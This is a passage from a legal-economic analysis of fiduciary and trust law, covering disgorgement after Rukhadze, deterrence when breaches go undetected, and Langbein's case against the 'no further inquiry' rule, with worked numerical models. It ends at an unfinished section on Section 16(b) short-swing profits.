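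Part of this criticism is right. Lord Briggs rejected the claim that a fiduciary "would have made it anyway", and his argument from duty covers both versions, but he did not address the half share as a distinct claim. Wilde is less convincing on the amount. He acknowledges that Cockerill was imagining that the defendants had stayed with Jaffe, though he suggests that they might well have stayed if they had not been disloyal. Even then, the Court of Appeal found it uncertain who would be party to the agreement, how the money would be paid and which sums would count as profit. Salford had never settled terms with the family either. Half of what Salford would have earned might have been much more or much less than half of the $179 million the defendants earned.

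Wilde answers the deterrence argument by pointing out that the defendants would still have lost some $90 million. In his view, equity takes away unauthorised gains but does not confiscate pay that a fiduciary would have earned. But on his own account, the defendants would never have had that $90 million if they had been loyal, so losing it would have left them no worse off. He concedes that all eleven judges who heard the case, at three levels of court, preferred the allowance to the expected share.

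*Accounting for Profits* disagrees with Wilde and calls the result obvious. It argues that the trial judge's findings meant the defendants would have lost even under a "but for" test. But that conclusion depends on Lord Leggatt's view of which act was the breach, since Cockerill never found that the disloyalty before the resignations had won the contract. The note's stronger argument is that principals often know less than their fiduciaries, so the law should push fiduciaries to disclose and ask for consent instead of acting in secret and arguing later about whether the principal would have agreed.

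Wilde also complains that Lord Briggs's test is vague. It can take several forms, and Lord Briggs said that some cases need no causal analysis, such as when a director pockets the rent from a company's property. Wilde thinks that this is taking the company's money, so we learn little from it about the no-profit rule. Lord Briggs accepted that a bare requirement of "sufficient connection" would be open to criticism, but declined to set a more precise test on the facts before him.

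Lord Leggatt was prepared to reconsider *Regal* and *Boardman* in a case where the fiduciaries had acted honestly and in their principal's best interests, and had made the principal a profit that was otherwise out of reach and that required them to invest their own money alongside. He found no justification in either decision for treating those facts as irrelevant. The *Rukhadze* defendants met none of these conditions. The majority gave less encouragement to fiduciaries who do meet them, since Lord Briggs described a principal's unexpected gain in such cases as generally "the necessary price to pay" for enforcing the rule strictly.

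## Whether taking the gain deters a breach that is seldom found

Lord Briggs thought the near-certainty of losing the profit kept fiduciaries out of conflicts, but a fiduciary loses the profit only if somebody finds out about it. In *Rukhadze* the defendants took over the recovery work openly, so nobody had to search for the breach. An agent who takes a secret commission may well get away with it, and if the most he can lose is the commission, he has little reason not to try.

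### What a hidden profit is worth

Suppose a fiduciary can gain G by breaking the no-conflict or no-profit rule, and a court will make him pay with probability p. If the court takes only the gain, he keeps G when he escapes and nothing when he does not, so he makes (1 − p)G on average. That is more than zero unless he is certain to pay. To bring the average down to zero, the court would have to order him to pay G/p, because he pays only a fraction p of the time. The calculation assumes that he cares only about money and values an even chance of $120 at $60.

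A disloyal fiduciary pays nothing unless someone discovers the conflict and then proves a breach. If d is the chance of discovery and v is the chance of proof once the conflict is known, the chance that he has to pay is p = d × v. Economists tend to treat p as a single number, but a strict rule affects its two parts differently. If the principal must prove disloyalty, v may be low for the reasons Lord Eldon gave, but it rises towards 1 if it is enough to prove that the trustee bought the property. The strict rule does not by itself change d, because a beneficiary who has never heard of the purchase will not sue under either rule.

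Take a gain of $120, an even chance of discovery, and a 40% chance of proving disloyalty after that.

| | Principal must prove disloyalty | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of discovery (d) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of proof after discovery (v) | 0.4 | 1 |
| Chance of having to pay (p) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average gain if the court takes only the profit | $96 | $60 |
| Payment needed for full deterrence | $600 | $240 |

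The strict rule cuts the average gain by more than a third, but the fiduciary still gains $60 on average. The effect shrinks as discovery becomes less likely. If d were only 0.05, the strict rule would reduce the average gain from $117.60 to $114. Strict rules are therefore a good response to breaches that principals find but cannot prove, but not to those that nobody finds.

Strict rules may indirectly change d, the chance that a breach is found. A beneficiary who knows she can win by proving only the purchase has more reason to search the land register or pay a lawyer. But a trustee who has already bought the property honestly, and then learns that no explanation will excuse him, has more reason to keep quiet.

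### Presuming disloyalty

Robert Cooter and Bradley Freedman addressed this weakness in *The Fiduciary Relationship* (1991), an early economic analysis of the subject. Kelly (2022), in *On Disgorgement and Punitive Damages in Trust Law*, recounts their comparison with a thief, who would hardly be deterred if the only penalty for being caught were returning the goods. They argued that the law makes up for weak enforcement and mild sanctions by presuming disloyalty when a fiduciary has a conflict. In trust law, the fiduciary cannot rebut this presumption.

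In the table, the presumption replaces 0.4 with 1. Hicks (2018), in *Do Constructive Trusts Deter Disloyalty?*, also treats "no further inquiry" as a way of raising p, but points out that enforcement still depends on detection. He thinks detection is especially unlikely with bribes and secret commissions. In *FHR European Ventures*, an agent took a secret commission of €10 million on the purchase of a hotel for €211.5 million. The buyers were content with the price until they learned of the commission. A hotel is hard to value, so the price did not reveal the commission. The agent and the payer also both want to hide such a payment.

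Cooter and Freedman also thought that disgorgement often contains a disguised element of punishment. Refusing a "but for" defence is one way a court can punish the fiduciary. Suppose a loyal fiduciary would have earned $60 of the $120 lawfully. Under the strict rule in the table, disloyalty also brings him $60 on average, so he gains nothing by it. If a court let him keep the lawful $60 even when caught, disloyalty would bring him $90 on average. A fiduciary with no lawful way to share in the profit has no $60 to lose, so disgorgement alone is still too weak to deter him.

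### Asking for permission

Easterbrook and Fischel were not wholly persuaded by this account. Their *Contract and Fiduciary Duty* (1993) treats fiduciary duties as unwritten contract terms, which makes disgorgement puzzling, since contract damages normally cover only the claimant's loss. Kelly quotes their answer, that taking the profit "induces the parties to contract explicitly". They thought an actual bargain better than a judge's valuation when nobody knows in advance which arrangement is best, judges value things unreliably, and the parties can negotiate cheaply once an opportunity appears. They also objected that fiduciaries need some reward to look for opportunities at all.

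Lambert (2007), in *Coase, Penalty Defaults, and the Disgorgement Remedy for Breach of Fiduciary Duty*, illustrates the argument with *General Automotive v Singer*. Singer was a star employee of a small machine shop. When customers brought work that the shop could not handle, he found another shop to do it and kept a fee. His employer had lost almost nothing, but the court made him hand over $64,000. Lambert thinks that if Singer had asked, the employer would have agreed to some version of the business, perhaps letting him carry on under closer supervision, or offering the service itself and paying him more. A court cannot tell which they would have chosen. The law gives the whole profit to the employer unless the parties agree otherwise, so Singer has a reason to raise the subject with his employer.

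In *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, Sitkoff (2014) calls this a penalty default, a rule that the better-informed party dislikes and can escape only by revealing what he knows. But the fiduciary will compare asking with hiding. In one of Kelly's examples, Tom, a trustee, leases trust property to himself for $100 less than the market rent, an arrangement worth $120 to him. If he tells the beneficiary, Bridget, and she agrees to let him rent at the market rate, he still gains $20. With the probabilities in the table, hiding the lease would bring him $60 on average even under the strict rule. When the court takes only his profit, he does better by asking only if his chance of having to pay is above five in six.

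So the bargaining argument still faces the problem of detection. Sitkoff acknowledges the "cunning fiduciary" who expects his profits to stay secret, and sees the growing use of punitive damages in the United States as a step towards deterring him.

### Multiplying the payment

Kelly would let the beneficiary choose between damages and disgorgement, as American trust law already does, and would multiply either one when trustees may escape liability. Suppose Tom, the trustee, always has to pay. If his breach costs Bridget, the beneficiary, $100 and earns him $80, damages of $100 are enough to deter him. If it earns him $120, damages would leave him $20 ahead, so Bridget should take the $120 instead. Kelly accepts that a breach can create more value than it destroys, but thinks Tom should then have to disclose the opportunity and get Bridget's approval, because the person who set up the trust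 chose her, not Tom, to receive its gains.

If Tom has to pay only one time in four, damages of $100 cost him $25 on average, so Kelly would quadruple them to $400. If the gain is $120 and he has to pay one time in five, disgorgement costs him only $24 on average, so the court should order him to pay $600. Kelly calls the extra $480 "punitive disgorgement" and notes that courts and scholars have given the idea little attention.

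On Kelly's reasoning, the triple payment that Lord Leggatt mentioned in *Rukhadze* would be right if one breach in three led to a payment. That reasoning sets the amount, but it does not answer Lord Leggatt's objection to deterrence that goes beyond taking the gain. *The Equipoise Effect*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, distinguishes optimal deterrence, which permits acts whose benefits justify their social costs, from complete deterrence, which is for acts that should never happen. Complete deterrence is easier to defend for a secret lease than for most conduct, because Tom can usually make the same deal lawfully by asking.

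American courts that award punitive damages against trustees generally do so for "egregious" breaches. Kelly would look instead at how hard the breach was to find, so a quiet, ordinary breach may need a large multiplier even though an outrageous theft that everyone could see needs none. A court should also avoid counting the difficulty of proof twice. Kelly's $600 assumes a one-in-five chance of paying, and the table's calculation of that chance includes the risk that Bridget finds the lease but cannot prove disloyalty. The strict rule removes that risk, so the right payment is $240.

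The strict rule means a judge doesn't have to find out why Tom leased the property to himself, but to apply the multiplier and calculate G/p, the judge has to know what share of similar breaches is never discovered. If the judge puts the chance of discovery at one in four when it is one in two, the order will be $480, twice what deterrence requires. The legal scholar Samuel Bray, whom Kelly cites, considers the case for punitive damages against trustees unproven. He argues that they would mostly deter cautious trustees, who need it least, and could weaken deterrence for reckless ones.

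Other losses can sometimes deter a fiduciary as a multiplier would. Hicks lists dismissal, damage to reputation and criminal penalties, which in the UK can reach ten years in prison for taking a bribe. If getting caught costs a fiduciary the $120 gain and a job worth $120 to him, a 50% chance of getting caught is enough to deter him. Some of these losses depend only on discovery, because a client can take business elsewhere without proving anything in court. They matter less for a family friend like Mr Poole, who has no other clients to lose.

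### How often trustees escape

Kelly says there are no reliable data on how often breaches of trust are detected. One study he cites, of fraud by companies, suggests an average detection rate of about 30%. At that rate, a gain of $120 would require a payment of $400, if every detected breach were proved. But company fraud is a rough guide to trusts, and Kelly gives several reasons to think detection is rarer there. Many beneficiaries are children or know little about finance. A disappointing investment may look like bad luck. Shareholders can sell their shares, but beneficiaries usually cannot leave a trust, and suing a trustee who still decides how much money they receive may be unwise.

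Some practising lawyers say that abuse by trustees is a great problem. Kelly admits that such evidence is anecdotal, and lawyers who bring claims against trustees see the disputes, not the trusts that run smoothly. The evidence is enough to show that discovery is far from certain, but not to choose between a multiplier of two and one of five.

His main example is the Bishop Estate, a charitable trust that Bernice Pauahi Bishop founded in 1884 to educate Hawaiian children. It once had more assets than Harvard and Yale combined. Each trustee received about $1 million a year, although the investments returned only 1%. An employee who was also a state senator charged $28,000 at casinos and sex clubs to the estate's card. He had to repay the money, but the trustees then gave him a bonus that covered the repayment and the tax on the bonus.

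A newspaper exposé, an investigation by the state attorney general and a federal tax audit eventually revealed all this. The tax authority threatened to withdraw the trust's exemption, which would have cost the trust nearly $1 billion, and a court removed the trustees. The attorney general was preparing to sue them for almost $200 million, but they settled with an insurance policy that the estate had paid for. Although their misconduct had been found, they returned no money themselves.

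### Insurance, insolvency and risks that people ignore

The formula G/p works only if the fiduciary pays out of his own pocket. Bratton and Sepe (2026), in *A Theory of Corporate Remedies*, argue that directors of American public companies often do not. Liability insurance and indemnities cover much of what directors owe in damages, and the company pays for both, so the shareholders largely fund their own compensation. Directors who do face large awards may become too cautious to make worthwhile investments. For companies without a controlling shareholder, Bratton and Sepe want courts to prefer injunctions, then disgorgement, then compensatory damages. They rank disgorgement above damages mainly because a court needs less information to order it. They think independent boards and other safeguards already provide most of the deterrence. Where one shareholder controls the company, they give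 deterrence more weight and accept large awards.

Insolvency limits multipliers more than it limits ordinary disgorgement. Suppose Tom has $30 of his own and the $120 he made. If a court orders him to pay $240, he can pay only $150, and with an even chance of getting caught he still gains $45 on average. He can pay an order for the $120 alone unless he has spent or moved the money. In *FHR*, the company that received the commission passed the money to a related company and to the man behind both, and was left with no assets. A constructive trust let the buyers pursue the money into life insurance policies and real estate.

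Hicks nevertheless doubts that constructive trusts add much deterrence, because few fiduciaries considering a breach know how they work. He also argues that fiduciaries will underestimate the chance of being caught. People tend to be over-optimistic about risks they think they can control, and an agent who hides a payment controls most of the evidence. Many people also treat small risks as zero. In one experiment, more than a quarter of participants would pay nothing to insure against a 1% risk of loss, and more than a tenth would pay nothing to insure against a 10% risk. A fiduciary who is sure he won't be caught will ignore a $600 penalty as easily as a $120 one. Hicks is applying general research on judgment, much of it from laboratories, so the size of the effect among trustees is uncertain.

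### Honest fiduciaries and duties to disclose

Langbein argues that the strict rule combined with disgorgement deters dishonest trustees too little, because they know they will often escape, and honest trustees too much, because they avoid deals that would have helped the beneficiary. Kelly replies that an honest trustee can disclose the deal and ask for approval, or resign. That is fair when the beneficiary is a competent adult, but less so when the beneficiaries include young children or people not yet born. Kelly also concedes that penalties would be excessive if they made many people refuse to become trustees.

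Making fiduciaries pay a multiple of their profit would punish one who acted openly but without valid consent more than deterrence requires. He was almost certain to have to pay, so taking the profit once already removes his gain. A court could avoid this by multiplying only the profits that a fiduciary concealed. It would then have to decide whether he had told anyone about them, which letters and accounts can often show, but it would not have to decide why he acted. Fiduciaries would also have a reason to disclose their profits before anyone asked.

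Raising the chance of discovery puts off fewer honest people than raising the penalty. Sitkoff lists trustees' duties that can help: to keep adequate records, to keep trust property separate from their own, and to tell beneficiaries in advance about significant or unusual transactions. These duties help more when the rule is strict. If they raised d from 0.5 to 0.8, the average gain in the table would fall from $60 to $24 under the strict rule. Where the principal had to prove disloyalty, it would fall only from $96 to $81.60, because many claims over the newly discovered breaches would fail in court.

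A duty to disclose does not make a dishonest agent report a bribe. It works better when someone else, such as a bank, a land registry or a co-trustee, has a record that could contradict him. The settlor may also have restricted what the beneficiaries can learn, perhaps for privacy or because some of them are young or troubled. Kelly notes that some settlors now appoint a "trust protector", who can receive the information and monitor the trustee on the beneficiaries' behalf.

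## Whether better fact-finding justifies a looser rule

Lord Eldon refused to examine trustees' purchases because he thought no court could discover the truth about most of them. Courts now have fact-finding tools that his lacked. In 2005 Langbein argued that American trust law should therefore give up the "no further inquiry" rule and let a trustee prove that a conflicted deal had served the beneficiary. His critics replied that better procedure helps courts less than he supposed. Both sides are weighing the drawbacks of a ban against those of an inquiry, but neither quantifies them.

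### The cost of a ban and the cost of an inquiry

Economists who study law distinguish rules from standards. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) defines the difference by when lawmakers or judges decide what the law requires. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule because lawmakers decide in advance what counts as too fast, whereas a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, since someone has to settle the answer beforehand, while standards usually take more work to apply, since drivers, lawyers and judges have to work it out each time. Rules therefore suit conduct that happens often and in much the same form.

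"No further inquiry" is a rule in this sense, and a requirement that a deal be in the beneficiary's best interest is a standard. Kaplow also warned against confusing the choice between rules and standards with the choice between simple and detailed laws. Lawmakers can write detailed rules, but people who complain that rules catch harmless conduct often compare a simple rule with a detailed standard. American legislatures wrote a more detailed rule when they let banks deposit trust cash with themselves but kept the ban on trustees buying the trust's house.

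A simple model shows what the choice between a ban and an inquiry depends on. The model does not come from any of these authors, and its figures are only examples. Suppose trustees propose many conflicted deals. A share b would benefit the principal, by B on average, and the rest would do harm averaging H. A ban that stops every deal prevents the harm, but the principal also loses the benefit of the good deals, which averages bB per proposed deal.

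If a court examines each deal instead, the inquiry itself costs c. The court wrongly clears a fraction e₁ of the bad deals and wrongly condemns a fraction e₂ of the good ones. The cost per proposed deal is then:

c + e₁(1 − b)H + e₂bB

Suppose 60% of the deals are good (b = 0.6), with B = $20,000 and H = $50,000. Except where the table lists other values, the court clears 30% of bad deals (e₁ = 0.3) and condemns 10% of good ones (e₂ = 0.1).

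| | Holding the inquiry | Bad deals that go ahead | Good deals lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | $0 | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Expensive inquiry | $5,000 | $6,000 | $1,200 | $12,200 |
| Cheap inquiry | $2,000 | $6,000 | $1,200 | $9,200 |
| Cheap inquiry that clears 60% of bad deals | $2,000 | $12,000 | $1,200 | $15,200 |

The cheap inquiry is better than the ban, which is slightly better than the expensive inquiry. But if the court clears 60% of bad deals, the inquiry rule would cost $13,200 even if inquiries were free. At $2,000 an inquiry, the rule is better than the ban only if the court clears fewer than 44% of bad deals.

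The model assumes that the ban stops every transaction, although trustees can obtain consent or a court's approval, and some will break the ban in secret. It also assumes that a court sees every deal, when most would never reach one. Finally, it treats the share of bad deals as fixed, although a looser rule might tempt trustees to propose more of them.

### From written questions to cross-examination

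In Eldon's Chancery, almost the only evidence apart from the parties' pleadings was written answers to written questions. Langbein explains that lawyers had to draft all the questions before they saw any answers, and could put them to each witness only once. If an answer had mentioned a neighbour who wanted the house Mr Poole bought, nobody could have asked a further question about her.

The court was also slow and expensive. Many of its officials owned their posts and charged litigants for unnecessary paperwork. Until 1813 the Lord Chancellor, who also sat in the Cabinet and presided over the House of Lords, had only one deputy, with restricted powers. The Chancellor passed much of the work to subordinates called masters, who might report years later. The lawyer George Spence wrote in 1839 that nobody with a determined opponent could begin a Chancery suit "with any reasonable hope of being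 alive at the termination".

Reform began in the 1820s. English statutes of 1851 and 1852 allowed parties to testify in their own cases and brought cross-examination into Chancery. England and most American states later merged equity with the common law, and the American federal courts adopted a single set of civil procedure rules in the 1930s. A beneficiary can now demand a trustee's documents before trial and have a lawyer question the trustee in front of a judge. Langbein calls the strict rule "Bleak House law", after Dickens's novel about a long-running Chancery suit. Like two of the judges in *Holder v Holder*, he thinks Eldon's fears are out of date.

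In the model, these reforms should reduce the cost of an inquiry and the number of mistakes. The cost has certainly fallen since 1802, but it is not small. The main dispute in *Rukhadze* lasted more than eight years, even though the rule kept most hypothetical questions out of the case.

How better fact-finding affects mistakes depends on what evidence exists. A trustee who wrote a letter about a coal mine under the trust's land is much more likely to be caught now than in Eldon's time. If he heard about the mine in conversation and wrote nothing down, he can still deny knowing about it. Cross-examination may expose the lie, but the court may also believe him if he lies confidently.

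Langbein also objects to Eldon's logic. Even if some trustees hide their wrongdoing, he sees no reason to refuse to examine a deal in which nobody hid anything. Eldon's answer in *Ex parte Bennett* was that a court could not reliably identify such deals. Langbein's objection therefore succeeds only if judges can now do so.

### Better records and longer disclosures

Besides procedure, Langbein points to better record-keeping. Modern trustees must keep clear accounts, and courts resolve doubts against those who fail to. In a bank's trust department, investment staff, accountants and review committees have to document their decisions for one another, and regulators inspect the files. Computers have made these records cheaper to keep and check.

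Trustees must also tell beneficiaries more than they once did. In the 1950s an American beneficiary usually had to ask for information, unless the trustee was dealing with the beneficiary on the trustee's own account. The Uniform Trust Code of 2000, a model statute for the states, requires trustees to volunteer the facts that beneficiaries need to protect themselves. This can include advance notice of a sale of land or of a family company. Langbein would keep this duty under his looser rule, so a trustee with a conflict would have to disclose the material facts before the deal.

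Langbein admits that records can miss irregularities and that amateur trustees keep worse records than banks do. The second point is awkward for him because he expects amateurs to be the main users of his defence. Professional trustees know they can ask a court for approval first and would usually rather do so. The defence would therefore be used most often where records are poorest. Langbein answers that a trustee with poor records would usually fail to prove his case. That would protect beneficiaries, but many honest amateurs would still lose.

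Regular reports do not help beneficiaries who cannot tell what the reports mean. Leslie (2005), in *Trusting Trustees*, describes *In re Anneke*, a 1949 Minnesota case. A trust company bought bonds slightly below face value, sold them to the trust at face value, and reported on the investments every six months to the person who had set up the trust. But the bonds came from a company with a different name, and the trustee never made clear that it essentially owned the investments. The beneficiaries did not object until 1948, about 22 years after the trust began.

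The trust deed gave the trustee wide discretion over investments and mentioned profits from its bond department, but the court held that this was not clear enough to permit self-dealing and made the trustee pay for the losses. Modern disclosure rules might have revealed the connection sooner. The strict rule did not speed up this discovery, but it meant that once the beneficiaries knew who had sold the bonds, they did not have to argue about whether a loyal trustee would have bought them.

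A 2025 Montana case shows how hard beneficiaries may still have to fight for information. *In breach-of-trust litigation where adequacy of fiduciary disclosure is in question*, a commentary that reprints part of Loring and Rounds's *A Trustee's Handbook* (2026), describes a trustee who leased trust land to a business that employed the trustee. The beneficiaries suspected self-dealing and asked for the business's tax returns and accounts. The trustee refused, and the trial court ruled for the trustee without a trial.

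The Supreme Court of Montana disagreed. It reasoned that beneficiaries would have no real right to information if they first had to prove the breach that the information might reveal. The decision supports Langbein's view that courts now take disclosure seriously. But the beneficiaries had to pay for an appeal before they could argue about the lease itself.

### Good deals that trustees are afraid to make

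Langbein's other main argument concerns the benefit that the ban destroys, bB in the model. Suppose a trust has to sell a Monet to pay taxes, and the trustee puts it in Sotheby's spring auction. If he makes the highest bid, the trust gets more than anyone else would have paid. But a beneficiary could later undo the sale or claim the trustee's profit on a resale, so a well-advised trustee will not bid.

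The traditional answer is that a trustee who wants the painting may discourage other bidders. Langbein thinks it far-fetched that one trustee's remarks would put off the world's museums and dealers. He concedes that the danger is real when an executor sells farmland at a local auction, because an executor who wants the farm has little reason to search the county for rival buyers.

Langbein also considers a trustee who secretly knows of oil under the land, a case much like Eldon's coal example. Under Langbein's proposal, the trustee would have to prove that he had not known. Langbein expects the risk of failing to prove this to deter most trustees who did know. It may, but a trustee who is confident nobody can contradict him has less to fear.

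The New York case *In re Kilmer's Will* (1946) is better evidence for Langbein. The executors of an estate had to sell a commercial property to pay taxes. They had it valued and received one offer above the valuation, from an investor named Cohen. Ely, one of the executors, thought the Woolworth company would pay more. The others agreed to turn Cohen down on the condition that Ely would buy the property at Cohen's price if Woolworth declined and Cohen did not renew his offer. Both happened, and Ely had to buy it.

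Some years later, beneficiaries asked the court to undo the sale, and it did. The judge had "no doubt" that the executors acted without ulterior motives, and found the price fair. But he feared that approving the sale would give less reputable fiduciaries a blueprint. Langbein finds such a plot wholly improbable, because several executors would have to cooperate and risk prosecution for perjury.

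The court had unusually good evidence in *Kilmer*. An outsider had set the price before Ely had any interest in buying, and the other executors had demanded his guarantee. Even so, once Ely had given the guarantee, he would gain if the property was worth more than Cohen's offer and Woolworth turned it down. Nobody can know whether that made him any less persuasive with Woolworth.

The Illinois case *In re Will of Gleeson* (1955) involved an emergency. Colbrook had rented farmland from Mrs Gleeson for two years. She died fifteen days before the next planting season, with no new lease agreed, and Colbrook became her executor and trustee. He leased the land to himself for another year and told two of the beneficiaries. He said that satisfactory tenants were hard to find at short notice. The court awarded his crop profits to the trust, although he had acted openly and the trust had lost nothing.

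Langbein concludes that the rule required Colbrook to let the land go unused. That is true only if nobody else would have rented it. A judge could ask whom Colbrook had approached, but Colbrook wanted the land himself and so had little reason to search hard for another tenant.

These cases show that the ban can punish useful conduct, but not how often it stops trustees from proposing useful deals. Leslie argues that Langbein has not shown that the rule prevents many such deals, because a trustee can ask the court or the beneficiaries for permission. If asking permission saved half the good deals in the model, the ban would cost $6,000 plus the expense of asking, against $9,200 for the cheap inquiry. Her argument is stronger for Ely, who could have told the beneficiaries about his guarantee when he gave it, than for Colbrook, who had fifteen days.

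Langbein considers the approval procedure too slow or expensive for some deals. Judges already apply a best-interest test when they approve a deal in advance, so he sees no reason why they could not apply it afterwards.

### A presumption that the trustee could rebut

Langbein's reform would change the American rule only by letting a trustee rebut the presumption that a conflicted deal was disloyal. The trustee would have to prove that he had undertaken the deal prudently and in the beneficiary's best interest. Anyone creating a trust could keep the old rule by specifying it in the deed.

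Under his test, the judge would not have to determine the trustee's motive, only whether a prudent trustee in the same circumstances would have expected the deal to benefit the beneficiary. Estate agents, valuers, lenders and lawyers could give evidence on that question. Ely would probably have won under this test.

A judge applying the test would still have to decide what the trustee knew, which here means whether Mr Poole had heard about the neighbour before he bought the house.

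Suppose that putting the burden of proof on the trustee leads the court to clear 20% of bad deals instead of 30%, but also to condemn 20% of good deals instead of 10%. The cheap inquiry then costs $8,400 instead of $9,200, because the total harm from bad deals in the model exceeds the total benefit from good ones.

Langbein would not go further and require "clear and convincing" evidence. American courts require it when someone asks them to accept a defective will, because the person who made the will is dead and cannot explain it. A trustee is usually alive and can testify, but he is also the witness with the most to gain from a false account, which is an argument for the higher standard.

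Langbein also proposes that a trustee who could prudently have asked for approval first but did not should pay the beneficiary's reasonable legal costs. This would shift more of the cost of the inquiry to the trustee, who caused it, but would not reduce the total.

He expects the reform to have little effect on the number of lawsuits, or perhaps to reduce it. He cites an Israeli judge's report that lawsuits fell after courts there began to forgive technical errors in wills, since nobody gained by proving a harmless mistake. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the parties to a trust dispute may disagree about whether a conflict was harmless, while anyone can see that a will lacks a signature.

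Section 61 of the Trustee Act 1925 already lets an English court relieve a trustee of liability if he or she acted honestly and reasonably and ought fairly to be excused. Langbein quotes a 2002 study that found no reported English case in which trustees had used the section successfully for a breach of their core fiduciary duties. He dislikes the section because relief does not depend on whether the deal was in the beneficiary's interest.

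### Whether trustees would behave worse

Leslie thinks the greatest danger of a looser rule is its effect on what trustees consider acceptable. The ban gives them a simple instruction not to do business with the trust. If they could profit whenever a deal was also good for the beneficiary, she expects some would stretch the limits and everyone would become less sure what is allowed.

This would change the share of bad deals, which the model holds fixed. For every 100 proposed deals, the cheap inquiry costs $280,000 less than the ban. Each additional bad deal would cost $17,000 on average ($2,000 for the inquiry plus a 30% chance of a $50,000 loss), so seventeen more would eliminate the saving.

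Neither side has measured this effect. Leslie expects it because beneficiaries are poorly placed to monitor trustees and have no share price to alert them to disloyalty. Langbein answers that carelessness is just as hard for beneficiaries to detect, yet courts consider a trustee's defence to that claim on its merits. His comparison overlooks motive, since a disloyal trustee stands to profit and so has more reason to hide what he did than a careless one, who usually gains nothing from his mistake.

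They also disagree about the lawyers who help people set up trusts. Langbein expects these lawyers to know which trust companies behave badly and to steer clients away from them. He reports that Leslie fears they won't, since a lawyer who hopes for future work from a trust company may not want to offend it.

### Facts that cheaper procedure cannot reveal

Licht argues that Langbein's argument applies only to information that can be obtained with enough effort or money. Reform made that information easier to obtain, but it did nothing about facts that the beneficiary cannot observe or that no one can prove to a court. When Eldon said that "no Court is equal to" discovering the truth in most cases, he was referring to this limit as well as to the amount of work.

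In the model's terms, Licht accepts that c has fallen but denies that e₁ has fallen for the facts that matter most. Suppose the evidence doesn't help a judge distinguish good deals from bad ones. The judge will then clear the same share of each. If that share is 30%, the court allows 30% of the bad deals and condemns 70% of the good ones, which costs $14,400 before the expense of the inquiry. If the judge clears none, the mistakes cost $12,000, as under the ban, and the parties have also paid for a hearing. With these figures, an inquiry without useful evidence always costs at least as much as the ban, even if the procedure is free.

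Few cases leave a judge with no useful evidence. Lind and Nyström thought that almost any observable fact could be proved at some price, and in *Kilmer* the court could compare Ely's offer with an outside one. Licht writes that unequal information resembles "a force of nature", but he also wants the law to reduce it. In his view, the duty of loyalty consists of full disclosure as well as the ban on conflicts. A fiduciary who obeys the duty to disclose creates some of the evidence a court would need, though a dishonest one will not obey it.

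The dispute is therefore partly about which deals are typical. Langbein accepts that a ban is right for conflicts that are very harmful and hard to detect, such as an athlete betting on their own team's games. He thinks trusts are different because so much evidence shows that trustees' conflicts can benefit beneficiaries. Licht has in mind a trustee with secret knowledge. A looser rule is easier to defend for a painting sold at Sotheby's than for a house sold privately, because the auction produces evidence that the trustee does not control.

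The American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers, kept the strict rule for trustees in its *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*. According to the official explanation, quoted in Loring and Rounds's handbook, the Institute thought it impractical for a court to second-guess a trustee's business judgment and feared that relevant evidence would disappear over the long life of a trust. It added that trustees control the records, which weakens Langbein's argument that better records will expose them. It also mentioned expense, so it did not think the reforms had solved the problem of cost either.

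### Changes to the American rule

Langbein considers trustees' pay the most widespread American exception to the strict rule. American law reversed the traditional English rule that trustees work unpaid. It allows them a reasonable fee, which a court can review, even though every fee comes out of the beneficiaries' money.

An American trustee who also acts as the trust's lawyer or estate agent can collect extra pay from the trust. But if he arranges the trust's insurance, he must hand over any commission the insurer pays him. In both cases he is tempted to choose the option that pays him. Langbein suggests that the law may treat the commission more strictly because the insurer, unlike the trustee, has no duty to keep records for the beneficiaries or disclose the payment to them. Though he doubts it is always justified, the distinction fits the argument from hidden facts well.

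The Uniform Trust Code keeps the ban on a trustee's own deals with the trust. But it adopts a rebuttable presumption, like the one Langbein wants for all conflicts, when the trustee deals with a spouse, a close relative, an agent or lawyer, or a business in which the trustee has an interest. According to the official comment, which Leslie quotes, the trustee must establish that the conflict did not affect the transaction. A fair price helps show this, as do terms similar to those an independent party would have received.

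Leslie objects that this lets institutional trustees profit from many deals that the law used to forbid, as long as they can argue that the conflict had no effect. That understates their burden, since the comment requires proof, but the proof it suggests is indirect. A fair price shows that, on the information available, the beneficiary did not lose money, but not that the trustee's interest had no effect.

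The states' exceptions for mutual funds vary in how much they protect beneficiaries. Leslie found in a 2005 survey that a few states made trustees choose between their commission and the investment fee, and others required trustees to tell beneficiaries about the fees. Most let trustees collect both without any special protection for beneficiaries.

Leslie points to lobbying in New York in 1992, when the state's bankers' association argued that its members needed the change to compete with banks elsewhere. The tax commissioner warned that the bill could erode the rule against self-dealing, but the bill passed. But Leslie also lists New York among the states that make the trustee choose between the two payments, so banks there did not get everything that banks got in other states.

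The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, went further for agents under a power of attorney. A durable power of attorney lets someone appoint an agent, often a spouse or child, to manage their property even after they lose mental capacity. The Commission's 1979 act did not cover the agent's duty of loyalty, so courts applied the strict common-law rule. Its later Uniform Power of Attorney Act provides that an agent who acts with care, competence and diligence for the principal's best interest "is not liable solely because the agent also benefits". Loring and Rounds disapprove of the change. In 2026 their handbook still described "no further inquiry" as the traditional rule for trustees, but included the Uniform Trust Code's narrowing of it.

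Better fact-finding cannot explain why the law became more lenient towards these agents. An incapacitated principal may notice nothing and be unable to testify, and a daughter who will inherit what is left of her mother's money has a reason to spend too little on her care. Langbein's reason for the reform is that many conflicts of this kind are harmless. A husband who uses his wife's money to repair the house they share also benefits, and a ban on conflicts would prevent the repair. In the model, the Commission in effect decided that b is high enough to justify some undetected abuse. The draft that Langbein describes let relatives and other interested people ask a court to review the agent's conduct, but this helps only if one of them notices that something is wrong.

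## Short-swing profits under Section 16(b) of the US Securities Exchange Act

The Uniform Law Commission loosened the strict rule for relatives who look after someone's money, but Congress imposed a strict rule on company insiders in 1934. Section 16(b) of the Securities Exchange Act makes them hand over short-swing profits, meaning profits from buying and selling their company's shares within six months. The drafters wanted a rule that applied regardless of insiders' intentions, because they thought nobody could prove those intentions. Insiders must also report their trades publicly, so economists can study how the rule affects behaviour, which they can hardly do with private trusts.

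### What a claimant has to prove

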